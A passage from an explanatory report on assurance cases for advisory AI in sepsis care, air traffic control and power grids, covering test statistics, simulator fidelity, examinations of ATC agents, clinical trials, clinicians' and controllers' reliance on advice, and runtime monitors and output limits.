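| Unusual | 5% | 21% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 2.0% | 3.1% |

The model is better overall but about four times worse for unusual patients. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row might adopt it for everyone. The hospital would do better to switch the model off for unusual patients, if staff can identify them in time.

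Testing on randomly chosen patients makes this problem hard to see. Among 1,000 random patients, only about 50 would be unusual, and even if the model made no errors on those 50, the upper limit on its failure rate for unusual patients would be 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. Showing that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 unusual patients would take 3,000 of them with no failures, or about 60,000 patients chosen at random. Testers can reduce this number by deliberately including more unusual patients, provided that they report the groups separately and weight them by their true proportions when calculating an average.

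### Simulated air traffic

Unlike sepsis researchers, the Project Bluebird team has a detailed simulator, which lets its agents see the consequences of their own choices. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer model of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The model draws on records of more than 20 million flights and runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed. An hour of traffic therefore takes just over a minute to simulate, which makes it practical to run tens of thousands of test cases.

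More runs reduce statistical uncertainty but do not correct errors in the simulator. If simulated aircraft descend more predictably than real ones, 30,000 successful clearances support a claim only about the simulated aircraft. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out an assurance case for the simulator and treats the agents' performance as dependent on the simulator's accuracy.

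Pepper and colleagues compared the simulator's predictions with a week of real flights. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, against 1,009 for a standard industry model. If it lasted two minutes, even the smaller error would put an aircraft off its predicted height by more than the vertical separation minimum of 1,000 feet. The simulator therefore also generates a range of plausible paths for each aircraft, so that an agent cannot rely on a single prediction. Pepper and colleagues leave rare events, such as radio failures and aircraft entering airspace without permission, to future work, although evidence about these events would be particularly important to a safety case.

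### An examination for agents

The simulator can count how often two aircraft come closer than five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, but a controller can work dangerously for an hour without this happening. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the five-month basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers into Machine Basic Training.

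The developers can run about 30 practice exercises as often as they like, but the examination exercises stay hidden, as they do for human trainees. In the examination, the agent controls simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises. For each one, an instructor writes a report and grades the agent's safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each area, and it must be satisfactory in all of them to pass. The examination leaves out radio communication and human factors, such as how a trainee recovers from a mistake.

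Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the examination in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that meet safety constraints. Hawk took the examination again in August, after its developers revised its rules using the assessors' comments.

| Agent and date | Areas the assessor judged satisfactory | Areas still below the standard |
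|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's second result as close to a passing grade, but Hawk still failed in one area, safety. Neither agent let two aircraft get too close. The assessors marked them down because they had not *ensured* separation, which means giving clearances that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or the controller gives no further instructions. For Hawk, the assessors noted six such failures and one unsafe clearance.

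Counting only separation losses would have given both agents a perfect score, but from very little evidence. By the 3/p reasoning, an agent that lost separation twice an hour on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing 90 minutes without a loss. The instructors learned far more from the same 90 minutes because they judged every clearance, including those that turned out well.

An instructor's grade is partly a matter of opinion. Carvell and colleagues asked at least seven instructors to grade each of 19 recorded exercises, some performed by agents and some by human trainees. The average correlation between two instructors' grades was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking. This is far better than chance, and the instructors were as consistent about agents as about trainees. The final decision by a separate assessor reduces this subjectivity but does not eliminate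 it.

Real-time conditions also affected the result. In the CANSO interview *Exploring the potential of AI*, NATS's research lead, Richard Cannon, said the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep pace with the instructor. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon attributed this to a lack of processing power rather than the design, but an assurance case needs evidence about the version that will run in the control room, at the speed controllers need.

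Neither Hawk nor Falcon learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning. The agent in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* did, but its pass in Machine Basic Training is part of the hypothetical scenario. The case study's discussion questions include whether this agent should take the assessment, and mention only rules-based and optimisation agents as having taken it. Another project paper, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), describes a plan to put a further agent through the assessment and grade its interpretability.

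### Running beside live operations

Silent running, or shadow mode, exposes problems that clean records and simulators can miss, such as a radar gap or a flight plan that arrives late. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* reports that Project Bluebird aimed to run such trials, in which researchers would compare agents' decisions with controllers' in real time.

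The comparison becomes less meaningful after the agent and the controller first disagree. Suppose the agent recommends turning aircraft A at 10:00, but the controller tells aircraft B to climb. From then on, the agent receives traffic that the controller has arranged, and nobody finds out whether the agent's turn would have caused another conflict at 10:05. This is the same problem as with the sepsis records, except that the data are new.

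Testers could use Project Bluebird's simulator, which Pepper and colleagues designed to take a live feed, simulate the aircraft in a chosen sector and replay the real movements of all the others. They could copy the traffic at 10:00 and simulate what follows the agent's turn. But the replayed aircraft would not react to the turn, so the result would become less realistic if the agent's choices affected neighbouring sectors.

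### Trials with real outcomes

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' doctors receive advice, so the sicker patients should be spread across both groups, including those whose illness the database does not capture. Any difference in outcomes beyond chance then comes from the advice and what people do with it.

Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) ran a trial at the University of Chicago, reported in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*. They had developed a machine-learning score that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from laboratory results and vital signs, and had validated it on records from another health system. In the trial, the score identified high-risk patients whose blood tests did not yet show an injury. A kidney specialist promptly visited 89 of them and advised their doctors on drugs, fluids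 and diet. The other 91 received usual care.

The score worked about as well on live patients as it had on records. Churpek and colleagues expected about 12% of the patients above its threshold to develop at least a moderate injury, and 16% did. The usual-care group is a better check because the early visits could not have affected its results. In that group, 12 of 91 patients (13%) developed such an injury.

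The early visits made no significant difference to the main measure, the rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Moderate or severe injury was somewhat more common with the early visits, at 17 of 89 patients, but chance could easily account for this. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

One possible reason is that doctors often did not follow the advice. In the early-visit group, they fully carried out 41% of the specialists' drug and fluid recommendations. In the usual-care group, where specialists came only once a problem had appeared, they fully carried out 68%, though there were few recommendations. Churpek and colleagues also accept that the advice may not work so early. They cite a larger trial, BigpAK-2, in which a package of preventive care reduced moderate or severe kidney injury after surgery from 22.3% to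 14.4%. In that trial, 47% of the intervention group received the package, compared with 5% of the usual-care group, so the two groups did receive different treatment.

A retrospective test of the score could show only that it identified patients at risk. The benefit also depended on whether doctors acted and whether their actions helped. A safety case for advice therefore needs separate evidence for each step. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that their alert led doctors to treat more of the 2,208 patients, but outcomes did not improve.

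An alert can also do harm that does not show in the overall result. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) randomised 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. A fixed rule detected a rise in creatinine, and for half of the patients the software then warned doctors and other prescribers whenever they opened the record. For the rest it logged a "silent" alert that nobody saw, so the team could compare patients at the same point in their illness. The kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of cases with visible alerts and 20.9% without.

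At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with visible alerts died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without. At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with alerts, but the difference could be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues could not explain the higher death rate at the non-teaching hospitals by changes in care, and they grouped the hospitals this way only after seeing the results, so the cause remains uncertain. They had not asked for consent because they thought the alerts were very unlikely to affect patients' welfare. The safety board's interim analysis, halfway through the trial, also pooled all the hospitals. A trial of a sepsis recommender could avoid this problem by giving its safety board separate results for each hospital and a rule for stopping the system at a single site.

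The supervised air traffic trial in the Turing Institute's case study would record every recommendation and the controller's response, with a dedicated safety officer watching. The officer protects passengers but also changes what the trial measures. If the officer catches mistakes that the controller misses, a trial without accidents shows only that the agent, the controller and the officer are safe together. Before removing the officer, NATS would need to know how often they had to step in. The case study acknowledges that nobody has previously set criteria for starting or stopping such a trial.

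### Evidence from everyday use

In July 2026, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij wrote in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms was still in research and development. An agent that recommends clearances therefore has no service record.

KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) describes the closest current example, an $875 million tool called SMART that the US Federal Aviation Administration is introducing, starting with a pilot project at three major airports in the Washington area. SMART recommends routes and schedules to the managers who plan the flow of traffic, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Don Beyer, who represents one of the affected districts in Congress, objected that his constituents would be "guinea pigs" for an unproven system.

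The company behind SMART sells a similar tool to airlines, whose dispatchers use it to plan flights. That experience could support claims about how well the software handles weather data or predicts congestion. It is weaker evidence that SMART would work for air traffic managers, because a dispatcher plans one airline's flights and a manager's decision affects everyone's. A few years of managers using SMART would be better evidence, but even a perfect record would not show that an agent can safely recommend a turn to a controller.

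## Evidence that operators catch bad recommendations

Even a well-tested advisory system will sometimes make a bad recommendation. Most safety cases for these systems therefore count the operator as a barrier, on the grounds that a doctor or controller will recognise bad advice and refuse it. Operators already make the same decisions without software, but someone who usually chooses a sensible dose may still accept a wrong one that a computer proposes, so evidence for the barrier has to come from watching how people respond to bad advice.

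### What the barrier depends on

An operator can refuse a bad recommendation only after noticing the problem. A dose ten times too high is easy to notice, but advice that resembles a common human mistake is much harder to catch because it looks normal to an operator who might have made the same mistake.

Operators also need enough time to catch a bad recommendation. In the early 1990s, a simulation study for the FAA measured how long controllers took to respond when software suggested a way to separate two aircraft. The response time included noticing, reading and understanding the message, and deciding what to do. A controller who rejects the suggestion needs more time, because somebody has to find another solution while the aircraft continue to converge.

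Two aircraft that are 30 nautical miles apart and approaching each other at a combined 900 knots, or 15 miles a minute, will be five miles apart in 100 seconds. If the controller takes 10 seconds to notice the AI's recommendation, 10 to read it, 30 to decide that it is wrong and 30 to work out an alternative, the pilot has 20 seconds left to hear the new instruction and turn the aircraft.

To check the software's advice, an air traffic controller needs information from another source. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, lists ways conflict-resolution software can fail. The software may solve one conflict and create another, or it may lack information that the controller has. A controller who knows that a pilot wants to avoid a storm can reject a turn towards it. But if the controller and the software both use the same outdated flight plan, the controller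 will not catch the mistake.

The operator must also have the authority to refuse a recommendation and the confidence to do so. A junior doctor may be free to reject the software's advice but hesitate if the hospital has praised the software or a colleague disagrees. A safety case needs evidence on each of these conditions for the people and workplace it covers.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

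Operators over-rely on an AI when they accept advice they should have rejected, and under-rely on it when they reject advice they should have accepted. Some researchers call these errors misuse and disuse, as in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Under-reliance also matters to a safety case, especially one that justifies the AI by the risks it removes, because ignored advice removes no risks.

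People sometimes reject correct advice and follow wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used an aid that recommended manoeuvres. They followed its advice in 75.3% of the trials where it was correct and 56.6% of those where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Giving them more information about how the aid worked made no significant difference in the trials with wrong advice.

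*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with West Point cadets. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people notice when an aid fails to warn them. Results differ so much between tasks and groups that a hospital cannot rely on a general figure for how often people catch bad advice.

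*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) gives three signs of excessive reliance:

- People accept advice more often than the system is right.
- They accept incorrect advice more often than correct advice.
- They give up a correct answer for bad advice more often than they give up a wrong answer for good advice.

The acceptance rate alone can be misleading, as in this invented record of 100 recommendations:

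| | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts | 80 | 10 |
| Doctor rejects | 10 | 0 |

The software is right 90% of the time and the doctor accepts 90% of its advice, so the doctor does not show the first sign. But comparing the columns shows that the doctor accepted 100% of the bad advice and only 89% of the good. To look for the third sign, researchers also need to know what the doctor would have done without the software. Jia and colleagues' workflow would show this, because the doctor chooses first.

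High acceptance in everyday use is poor evidence that operators are checking. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites officials in Catalonia who use software to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions that a prisoner will reoffend are correct. Most of its assessments may be accurate predictions of low risk, so these figures do not prove that the officials accept its predictions indiscriminately. But the agreement rate is not evidence that they catch the incorrect ones.

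### The Imperial College simulation

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for sepsis. In the study, 38 intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor examined the patient and chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor. A screen then showed a recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could change the doses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

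The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, and each doctor's set had four safe and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme underdoses or overdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe, so that the doctors would begin with some trust in the system.

The study included 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. Doctors stopped the unsafe advice in 63 of those 76 trials (83%), and they stopped safe advice in 29% of the trials that presented it. If requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count as catching unsafe advice, the rate rises to 92%. In the remaining six trials, the doctor neither stopped the unsafe advice nor asked for help.

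The paper's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians "rejected" unsafe advice, compared with 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes requests for help. Doctors asked for a second opinion in 36% of trials with safe advice, so the equivalent figure for safe advice must be between 36% and 65%. A safety case should use 83% for refusals and present the 92% separately, stating that it assumes a senior doctor is available in time and rejects the advice.

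Some requests for a second opinion may have had little to do with the advice. Doctors wanted one in 40% of trials before they had seen any recommendation, and in 57% after unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. A ward that relies on juniors at night would therefore need evidence that a senior colleague answers their calls.

The 29% of "safe" recommendations that doctors stopped may include some they had good reason to stop, because the researchers' "safe" doses were reasonable but not necessarily the best, and doctors disagree widely about sepsis treatment. The figure is still a useful comparison, because a doctor who stopped 29% of recommendations at random would catch 29% of the unsafe ones. The doctors caught 83%, so they were clearly distinguishing between safe and unsafe advice.

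An extreme recommendation can influence the dose a doctor chooses even if the doctor refuses it and would never let a machine carry it out. After unsafe advice, the doctors changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. By comparison, in the half of the group whose eye movements the researchers recorded, a doctor's first choice was typically only 0.04 from the group's average.

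The simulation also tested the doctors' confidence. In one unsafe trial per doctor, the "nurse" made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. The doctors held to their decisions in 95% of cases, but two junior doctors who had wanted to stop the unsafe advice agreed to let it go ahead. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, but they show that a nurse, whom a bow-tie diagram might include as a further barrier, can also persuade a doctor not to stop unsafe advice.

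### What the eye-tracking adds

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where the doctors looked. It was published separately, about six months earlier, but its data come from the same experiment, so a safety case that cited both papers as independent evidence would count the same doctors twice. The eye-tracking data cover 19 of the 38 doctors, because the glasses did not work reliably for the others. Senior doctors made up 32% of this smaller group, compared with 55% of all 38.

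The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, which averaged 94 fixations each for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, but Nagendran and colleagues warn that the group was too small to rule out a real difference. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of the four kinds of explanation did not match how much they looked at each kind.

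The clinicians also did not look back at the chart and the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice, perhaps because they had just examined the patient and chosen a dose. A plausible explanation for the high catch rate is that they compared the number on the screen with their own. If so, the 83% may not apply to a ward where the recommendation appears before the clinician chooses a dose, which is the more common design. The experiment did not test that arrangement.

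### Doctors who improve poor advice

Extreme doses are the easiest bad advice to recognise. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied advice from a real model that was poor but not extreme. For each patient, the model finds 100 similar moments in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

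The first test used the records of 6,928 patients the model had not learned from. Off-policy evaluation estimated that the model's recommendations were worth 2.97 points more on the reward scale than the care the patients had received. The advantage disappeared in complex cases. The estimate for the model was 2.98 points below the doctors' for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and 1.43 points below where the plausible treatments differed widely. Either shortfall could be due to chance, but the drop compared with simpler cases was statistically significant. The model kept most of its advantage for the most severely ill patients, so the problem seems to be complexity rather than severity.

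The researchers then gave 228 American critical care doctors at least four complex written cases each, one of them without advice. They randomly assigned each doctor one of three formats of advice. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment, and the researchers counted how often doctors chose one with the top rating.

| What the doctor saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Estimate if doctors had always followed the advice |
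|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. They also did significantly better than doctors who saw options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the less prescriptive formats to make doctors think for themselves.

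Doctors who saw the recommendations chose the exact recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which suggests some over-reliance. But when the advice was poor, many doctors chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the vasopressor. These adjusted plans were far more likely to be top-rated than plans that departed further from the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected recommendation prompted the doctors to reconsider the case.

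Warnings could also mislead doctors. When given a poor list of treatments to avoid, doctors chose treatments on it in only 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without advice, even though some of those treatments were good. Replacing recommendations with warnings may therefore not remove over-reliance.

A safety case could cite this experiment as evidence that doctors improve on poor advice. It is weaker evidence that the advice improves doctors' decisions, because none of the formats led to significantly better decisions than no advice. The experiment also does not measure how often doctors catch dangerous advice, because a treatment without the top rating could still be reasonable. The specialists thought that at least three treatments in every case were somewhat likely to help.

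### Evidence from air traffic control

In air traffic control, there is more evidence that people reject good advice than that they catch bad advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) followed up an earlier experiment in which software suggested ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Some suggestions were replays of each controller's own earlier solutions. The controllers did not know this, and they rejected 25% of these replays.

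Distrust of automation may explain the rejections, and controllers in the follow-up did rate a human source of advice more favourably in questionnaires. But they were also not always consistent. When 14 controllers solved the same disguised conflict four times, only ten solved it the same way each time. Some of the rejections could therefore be ordinary changes of mind.

Stroeve and colleagues describe a newer system, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), which proposes a landing and takeoff order for aircraft on a single runway. When ISA changes the order, the display blinks for ten seconds. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops and the new order stays on the screen, so it is unusually hard to tell whether the controller accepted the change or didn't notice it.

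In one scenario, a controller looks away during the blinking, returns to the changed order and is late clearing an aircraft for take-off. By then an arriving aircraft is close to the runway, and its crew has to abandon the landing. The controller has followed the advice without judging it, so a safety case for ISA could not count the controller's lack of objection as a check.

Eight controllers tried ISA in a full simulator of the tower at Alicante airport in 2025. They found it useful as an extra safety net, but Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether controllers detect its errors. In an earlier workshop, controllers discussed how ISA might fail and concluded that they could compensate. Their judgment helps identify hazards, but it does not measure how often they would succeed. The workshop's recommendations included testing controllers with false alarms.

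Experience with other automation suggests caution. Cindy Hendrikse, who worked in air traffic services in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in several countries for her doctorate. Her findings, reported on allAfrica, include complacency, over-reliance and fading manual skills. The participants said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none of them knew how their workplaces were already using it. Controllers cannot check a system's advice if they do not know the system is there. The survey is a reason to run tests, but it cannot replace them because survey answers do not show how often over-reliance led to an error.

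### Why the failure rates should not be multiplied

It is tempting to combine the evidence on the model with the evidence on the operator. The retrained AI Clinician made hazardous recommendations at 1.9% of the decision points in old records, and the doctors in the Imperial simulation failed to stop 17% of unsafe advice. Multiplying the two gives the residual risk, the share of recommendations that are hazardous and still get past the doctor:

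1.9% × 17% ≈ 0.3%

This is about one recommendation in 310, which might not be low enough even if the figure is right. If failures were independent, a patient who received 30 recommendations would have roughly a 9% chance of at least one such failure. The one-in-310 figure is also uncertain, because the simulation's results are compatible with a miss rate from 9% to 25%.

There is a more basic problem with the calculation. The correct formula is

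P(hazardous and not stopped) = P(hazardous) × P(not stopped, given that it is hazardous)

Both probabilities must refer to the same kind of hazardous advice. The 1.9% covers every dose that broke one of four rules based on blood pressure and fluids, while the 17% comes from extreme doses designed to look wrong to most clinicians. Festor and colleagues note that such doses could lead to overestimates of how often doctors would stop unsafe advice.

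The model and the doctor may also make the same mistakes. In the old records, doctors left dangerously low blood pressure untreated at 54% of the decision points where it occurred. Some had good reasons, but a doctor who would have withheld treatment by mistake is unlikely to object when the model recommends withholding it. Suppose that half of the hazardous advice consists of extreme doses, which doctors miss 17% of the time, and half matches their own habits, so that they miss it 54% of the time:

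(0.95% × 17%) + (0.95% × 54%) ≈ 0.67%

The residual risk is now about twice as high, although the model is no worse. An automatic check that blocked extreme doses would reduce the total risk, but the bad advice that still reached the doctor would be harder to catch. The developer therefore could not claim the full benefit of the check and still assume that the doctor stops 83% of the rest.

One in three trials in the simulation involved unsafe advice. On a ward the share might be nearer 1.9%, and doctors may be less watchful after long runs of good advice. The doctors in the simulation were also under no time pressure. They took more than five minutes per patient on average and had no other patients waiting. The researchers then asked them directly whether they would stop the advice, which would not happen on a busy ward.

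Using so many unsafe trials is practical because, at a rate of 1.9%, researchers would need about 4,000 recommendations to observe 76 hazardous ones. A simulation could instead plant a few errors in long, busy shifts, using mistakes that the particular model makes. This would cost more than the Imperial experiment and produce fewer errors to count, but it would measure the miss rate under conditions closer to those on the ward.

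The residual risk also leaves out the doctor's own mistakes. A doctor who rejects good advice may choose a worse dose. The hospital therefore needs to compare all the harmful decisions doctors make with the system to those they make without it.

### Operators as holders of blame

Critics object that the person with the final decision may serve less as a barrier than as someone to blame. In an analysis they describe as speculative, Stroeve and colleagues consider who might be liable after an accident involving ISA. The controller could be liable for trusting wrong advice, because the controller was in command, and could also be liable for ignoring correct advice. The company would benefit from good advice, while the controller would bear the legal risk of judging it.

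One argument draws on "just culture", aviation's principle that staff should not be punished for honest mistakes. If another controller would probably have made the same mistake, it is unfair to blame the one who made it, because the system produced the behaviour. Reliable software encourages people to rely on it, particularly if managers use its success as a reason to schedule more traffic. New controllers who have always worked with the software may never gain the experience needed to overrule it.

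Operators can keep the final decision despite this objection. They often know things that the software does not, and the doctors in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment made good use of their freedom to decide. But a safety case cannot treat operators' responsibility for a decision as evidence that they can catch bad recommendations. If calm, well-informed doctors let 17% of extreme advice through, then some failures on a ward are predictable, and the hospital has to plan for them in advance.

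An assurance case that relies on the operator should therefore specify what the employer must provide, such as a maximum number of patients per doctor, a senior colleague on call, training with examples of the system's errors, and a written right to refuse its advice without immediately giving a reason. The barrier depends on these conditions as much as on the doctor. If the hospital halves the night staff, evidence from doctors who had five minutes per patient no longer supports the claim that its doctors will catch bad recommendations.

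## Checking and recording each recommendation

Software that stopped some bad recommendations would leave fewer for operators to catch. Tests of a model and studies of its operators describe its advice in general, but they cannot establish whether a particular recommendation, such as a patient's dose, is a good one. A hospital or control room needs evidence about that recommendation before the operator acts on it, and may need more afterwards to find out what went wrong.

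Checking a proposed action is often easier than finding one, and it does not require knowing how the model found the action. Anyone can verify a finished sudoku by looking for repeated digits, even if the solver guessed. Adelard applies this reasoning to AI that searches a huge range of designs or plans. If conventional software can reliably tell a good result from a bad one, the AI may be acceptable even if it fails very often, because people use only the results that pass.

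This argument depends on a reliable check, which some tasks don't have. Engineers can calculate whether a turn would keep two aircraft apart, but nobody can calculate the right vasopressor dose for a patient with sepsis. Software can therefore only stop vasopressor doses that are clearly wrong.

### Three kinds of monitor

A monitor is a program that runs beside the model and intervenes when it detects a problem. Adelard describes three kinds, which examine the model's inputs, internal state and outputs.

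An environment monitor checks whether the inputs fall within the operating domain. It can easily catch an impossible blood pressure or a missing laboratory result, but it works less well if the developer has described the domain in general terms. For example, a vision system may be meant for "good lighting", which no simple program can judge from an image. A monitor could learn from the training data which inputs are normal, but it would share any gaps in those data. Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods of this kind. The developer can instead narrow the domain to conditions that a simple program can check, or change the surroundings, such as by installing lamps. A narrower domain is safer but leaves more patients or traffic situations without advice.

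A health monitor examines the model itself for signs of uncertainty. The developer may train the model to produce a confidence figure, measure how strongly it favours one answer, or rerun it on slightly different inputs to see whether the answer changes. The first two methods have the same weakness as the air traffic agent's policy entropy, which is that a model can be confident and wrong.

A behaviour monitor checks the output against fixed rules, such as a maximum dose. It is the easiest of the three to build and test, but it can only catch errors that someone has written a rule against.

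The invented dosing model from earlier is a useful test. Its recommended dose peaks at 0.66 when the pressure is 62, but the intended dose at that pressure is 0.16.

| Monitor | Rule | Result at a pressure of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The pressure must be between 50 and 70 | No alarm |
| Health | The dose must change by less than 0.05 when the pressure changes by half a point | Alarm: the dose at 61.5 is 0.42 |
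| Behaviour | The dose must not exceed 0.65 | Alarm: the dose is 0.01 too high |

The behaviour monitor only just catches the error. If the peak were half as high, the model would recommend 0.41, still about two and a half times the intended dose, and only the health monitor would raise an alarm. A model that recommended 0.15 too much at every pressure would pass all three checks, because its doses would be steady and below the maximum.

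When a monitor detects a problem, the system has to reach a safe state or hand the task to something else. Adelard expects that this will usually be a person, because a company that had conventional software for the task would probably not have bought the AI. In an advisory system, the monitor can withhold the recommendation, but the display has to show that it has done so, because a blank space could also mean that the patient needs no change. The doctor must also be able to manage without the advice, often for an unusual patient, so a safety case cannot count withholding as safe if the hospital has cut its staff on the assumption that the software will always be available.

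### Limits on the output

A developer can go further and limit the output so that no possible value is harmful. Adelard gives three sources of such limits. The component's design may allow only certain values, a conventional program may cap the output, or a physical stop may prevent a valve from opening too far. The rest of the system can then use any output without checking whether it is correct.

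Capping can hide a fault from an operator. Suppose a faulty model produces a dose of 6.5 and a program reduces it to the maximum of 0.65. The doctor sees a high but plausible dose. If the program withheld the recommendation instead, the fault would be obvious.

It is also hard to show that everything within the limits is harmless. The developer has to consider combinations, since a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose might each be safe alone but not together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, points out that a command can't be judged on its own because its consequences depend on the situation. A vasopressor dose of 0.5 may be necessary at a blood pressure of 50 and dangerous at 95. Advice to give nothing is below every maximum but can kill a patient whose blood pressure is very low. The limits therefore have to change with the patient's condition, which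 makes them only as reliable as the measurements of that condition.

Even a complete proof of harmlessness would not show that the system is useful, because a random number generator restricted to the same limits would be equally harmless. Tighter limits make harmlessness easier to prove but also reduce the maximum benefit of the advice.

### Checking a change to the power grid

Power grids allow a much stronger check. Germany spent €2.9 billion in 2024 on managing overloaded lines, largely by paying power stations to change their output. Operators can sometimes relieve a line more cheaply by opening or closing switches to redirect the power. Software can suggest which switches to use, and engineers can then calculate the resulting flows.

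European operators also check what would happen if any one line, generator or other element failed. Under the N-1 criterion, the remaining elements must be able to carry the power.

A small example shows why both calculations matter. Suppose three parallel lines carry 1,000 megawatts from a windy region to a city. Line A conducts twice as easily as B or C, so it carries twice as much as either. It is overloaded, and the software recommends switching it off.

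| Situation | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 450 | 600 | 600 |
| Now | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Now, if B fails | 667 | 0 | 333 |
| A switched off | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| A switched off, then B fails | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Switching off A removes the present overload. But if B then fails, C has to carry 400 megawatts more than its limit. Engineers can combine the possible failures into one number:

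overload = Σ max(highest flow on the line after any single loss − the line's limit, 0)

The sum covers all the lines. The overload is now 217 megawatts, all of it on A. Switching A off would raise it to 800, because B and C could each exceed their limits by 400 if the other were lost. The recommendation should therefore fail. If the grid had a fourth line identical to B and C, the same action would pass, because the three remaining lines would carry 333 megawatts each, or 500 each after the loss of one. An engineer can do this calculation without knowing why the software suggested the action.

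Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, apply such a check to real European grids. Their program suggests actions by making random changes to combinations of switches and keeping the best, without using a learned model. It tests more than half a million combinations in three minutes, using a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage to reach this speed. A slower, more accurate calculation that includes voltage then tests the promising candidates, starting with the 20 failures that looked worst in the simplified one. Operators see only the candidates that pass.

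On one of the two grids Westerbeck and colleagues studied, only 16.9% of the candidates passed, so a control room that relied on the simplified calculation would have received mostly bad advice. About a quarter failed because the overload or the number of overloaded lines increased, though the simplified calculation had predicted an improvement. Many others failed because the accurate calculation could not find a stable solution, which they suspect was often a sign of voltage collapse. The search itself may partly explain the high rejection rate, because a program that picks the best of half a million estimates will tend to pick ones that are too optimistic.

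The best candidate that passed reduced the overload from 2,637 megawatts to 905. Another reduced it to 918 with simpler switching, and Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators would prefer it because the difference is barely larger than ordinary forecast errors. Their data for each grid came from a single moment on a past day, and they warn that other moments give very different results. In May 2026, planners at two grid companies were evaluating the software.

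Passing this check supports the claim that the switching reduces the overload, but not that the grid is secure afterwards. The better candidate still left 905 megawatts of overload, which operators would have to remove by changing the output of power stations.

### What the power-flow check leaves out

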